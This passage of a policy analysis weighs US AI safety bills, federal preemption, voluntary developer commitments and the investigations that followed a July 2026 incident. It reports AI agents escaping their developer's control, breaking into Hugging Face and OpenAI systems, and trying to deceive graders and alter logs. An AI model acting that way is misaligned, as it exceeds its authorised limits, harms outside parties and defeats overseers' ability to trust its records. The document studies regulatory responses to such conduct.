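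Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill. Developers would have to publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Commerce Department and protect whistleblowers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model's release or use. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer, and would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of this kind.

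The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders restricting a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The same article describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require prompt reports of material incidents, including loss of control over agents, dangerous hacking abilities and failures of critical safeguards. Grande reports that Cantwell presented it as a way to address "catastrophic" risks, though the reporting requirements would also cover much smaller events.

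The July intrusion is a useful test of each proposal.

| Proposal | What would trigger it | Would July have met it? | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 or the RAISE Act | A listed critical safety incident | Arguably, because agents tried to deceive graders and alter logs | Receive a report |
| California's proposed wider definition | Loss of control | Yes, since the proposal names the attack | Receive a report |
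| Senate negotiators' draft | An unsafe model that a company plans to release | No for the research model; possible for GPT-5.6 Sol | Block the release |
| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Right kind of event, but probably not a large enough risk | Ask a judge to halt release or use |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Probably not | Issue an emergency order, including for internal use |
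| Cantwell's framework | A material incident, such as loss of control over agents | Yes | Receive a report |

Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. If Hugging Face lost $20 million (an invented figure), it would take 50 such break-ins to reach $1 billion. But Anthropic's test concerns future risk, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster.

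Much would depend on how likely the disaster has to be. If a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss were enough, the government would have had a respectable argument in July, when hundreds of agents had just broken into a company that distributes software and models to much of the AI industry. The government would almost never win if the loss had to be more likely than not. To avoid a dispute over what "foreseeable" means during the first emergency, the final wording should specify a probability or at least tell judges to weigh likelihood against severity.

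Readers also have reason to be wary when a developer proposes the conditions under which a court could stop it, because the high threshold protects Anthropic as well as its rivals. The threshold may still be right, since a halt could cost a company billions and a hostile administration could misuse the power. But requiring a judge's approval is a good protection against misuse, so Congress could reasonably pair that requirement with a lower threshold for a pause of a few days than for an indefinite ban.

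None of these halt powers would have helped once the break-in began, because OpenAI did not connect the agents to the attack until July 20, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. The powers could have helped on July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of its package service. That discovery would probably have counted as a loss of control under Cantwell's framework. If her framework used New York's 72-hour deadline, a report to the government would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would not have been due until July 20, a week after the intrusion ended.

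A report on July 8 would still have needed a reader at the agency able to notice that OpenAI had restarted its tests the day before, and to ask why. The best design would therefore set a low threshold for reporting and a higher one for stopping, and give the agency a right to ask questions in between.

Other bills go further. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a way to shut their systems down and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency. One of its criteria for superintelligence is the ability to break into secured systems without authorisation. The July agents had that ability, but so do many human burglars and hackers. The bill has other criteria too,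 according to Crowell & Moring's summary, but a ban needs a definition that separates dangerous autonomy from ordinary hacking skill.

### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets stricter state rules stand. If Congress gave developers seven days to report an incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and override only California's 15-day deadline.

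Technology companies have sought federal limits on state AI laws several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The order could not itself cancel a state law, which only Congress or the courts can do, but political pressure can be enough to stop a state bill from passing. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate that a Republican's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill later failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

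House proposals differ on how far federal law should override state AI laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early plan from Obernolte and Trahan to override state laws for three years. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to a three-year freeze in a House draft. The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced in July, would bar states from adding substantive duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan proposed replacing this bar with a federal minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft would also override some state laws.

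Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses, and that some may withdraw services from states with difficult rules. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA attributes to faster adoption of AI, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions.

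Schruers' argument applies better to laws on chatbots and age checks than to frontier safety laws. The state frontier laws place their main duties on a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California and New York define an incident the same way. Companies of that size can afford to file incident reports in both states. The argument would be stronger if many states required different audits, or if each state could halt a model used nationwide.

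Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill failed, opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He objects to freezing state law for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which ordinary legal rules could resolve direct conflicts.

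A single national power to halt models makes sense, because a judge in one state is badly placed to weigh risks and benefits for the whole country. For safety plans and incident reports, however, the states already have working rules, and a federal ceiling would remove them before anyone knew whether the federal agency could do the job. A federal floor, which would let states keep stricter rules, would be safer at first. Congress could reconsider it after a few years of federal enforcement.

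The November elections make a federal minimum standard more likely because Democrats will hold majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto.

### Voluntary promises

On September 29, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" with Trump at the White House. They promised to maintain "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The Associated Press reported that the accord also calls for an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court could order a signatory to comply.

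The developers have made a more specific promise, to let evaluators from other organisations work inside their laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, and committed Anthropic to it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo and two other groups were its first large step towards keeping the promise.

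The best argument for such voluntary promises is their speed. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI will probably end before California publishes its criteria for approved auditors, and well before auditors have to register in 2029. The accord came eleven weeks after the break-in, while Congress has still passed nothing. Voluntary evaluators can also examine training runs that no American regulator has the right to inspect. Legislators can copy the evaluators' methods if they work, and won't have a law to repeal if they fail.

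The companies also have some commercial reasons to keep their word. Customers don't want agents that attack strangers, and staff may leave a company that ignores its own rules. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who rejected Amodei's idea of a coordinated slowdown, said that unsafe laboratories should shut down and that developers face enormous liability for damage. In his view, companies already have enough reason to be careful.

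That view is hard to reconcile with the summer's events, since several developers had the same incentives and still lost track of their agents. Promises are also least reliable when they are hardest to keep. A company that has fallen behind a rival can narrow its evaluators' access or let their contract expire, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may not complain loudly. METR admitted that this kind of concern had influenced some of its judgment calls in July.

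Public promises can still sometimes be enforced. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, which consumer protection law forbids. California makes this argument in alleging that OpenAI misled people about how strictly it controlled its tests. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. But both rules reward vagueness, because a promise to have "robust" controls is hard to break. The accord would be stronger if each signatory named its auditor, gave the auditor a right to publish, and put these terms into the safety plan that California can enforce.

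### The investigations so far

Existing laws also give several public bodies the power to investigate developers, although none of these laws was written with runaway agents in mind.

| Investigator | Legal power | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demands for documents and testimony about unfair or deceptive practices | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October; no lawsuit publicly known |
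| California's attorney general | Investigative subpoena under state law | Lawsuit filed on November 16 |
| US Senate | Hearings and subpoenas to inform legislation | Hearing on September 30; a bill announced the next day |
| Florida's attorney general | A court order under the state's deceptive trade practices law | Motion filed on September 28; no ruling publicly known |

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the demands. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency also intends to question senior executives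 under oath. The FTC plans to send demands to other organisations later, which could produce evidence from outside the two developers.

The FTC's usual powers do not fit the July attack well. The agency would have an easier case if a company had made false claims about its safeguards than if it had been careless. An unfairness case requires substantial harm to consumers, and the main victim was another company. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It typically obtains an order requiring better conduct, then seeks fines if the company breaks it. For a developer, such an order could include years of outside assessments, which neither California nor New York now requires. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in hacking tests that end in real hacks. He also sits on the White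 House's AI task force, whose main purpose seems to be promoting American leadership in the industry, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

California's subpoena has led to the clearest result. The California Department of Justice announced a broad inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, covering testing and models already in use. A subpoena only demands information and, as Tom's Hardware stressed, this one did not mean investigators had found a violation. Seven weeks later, the state sued. The two sides still disagree about how fully OpenAI answered the state's questions, so a judge may have to decide what the company must hand over.

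Congress can compel testimony, and its inquiries can produce laws and public evidence, but it cannot fine a developer or order it to change its tests. Hawley's hearing led to a bill, but his party loses its majority in January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. That would be a good opportunity to request the internal messages that OpenAI's report leaves out.

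Florida's proposed ban on developing models without outside approval is the most drastic remedy. Attorney General James Uthmeier's motion also covers children's use of ChatGPT, safety claims in advertising, and the chatbot's use of human-sounding language. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has in effect asked governments to "tie them to the mast", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with additional safeguards, and it has since resumed training.

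A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that waiting for trial would cause irreparable harm. In requesting one, Uthmeier argues that when a statute expressly allows the state to seek an injunction, the state need only show that it is likely to win, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. A federal judge had already sent the case back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

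Even if the judge accepts that argument, the ban on development will be hard to justify. The state's strongest claims concern what OpenAI told Floridians about ChatGPT, and a court could fix misleading advertising without controlling research in California. The judge would also have to specify who could approve a model and by what standard. A judge in Highlands County has no AI experts on staff and no list of qualified assessors. California is still writing its criteria for assessors, and Congress has not yet decided who should test the models.
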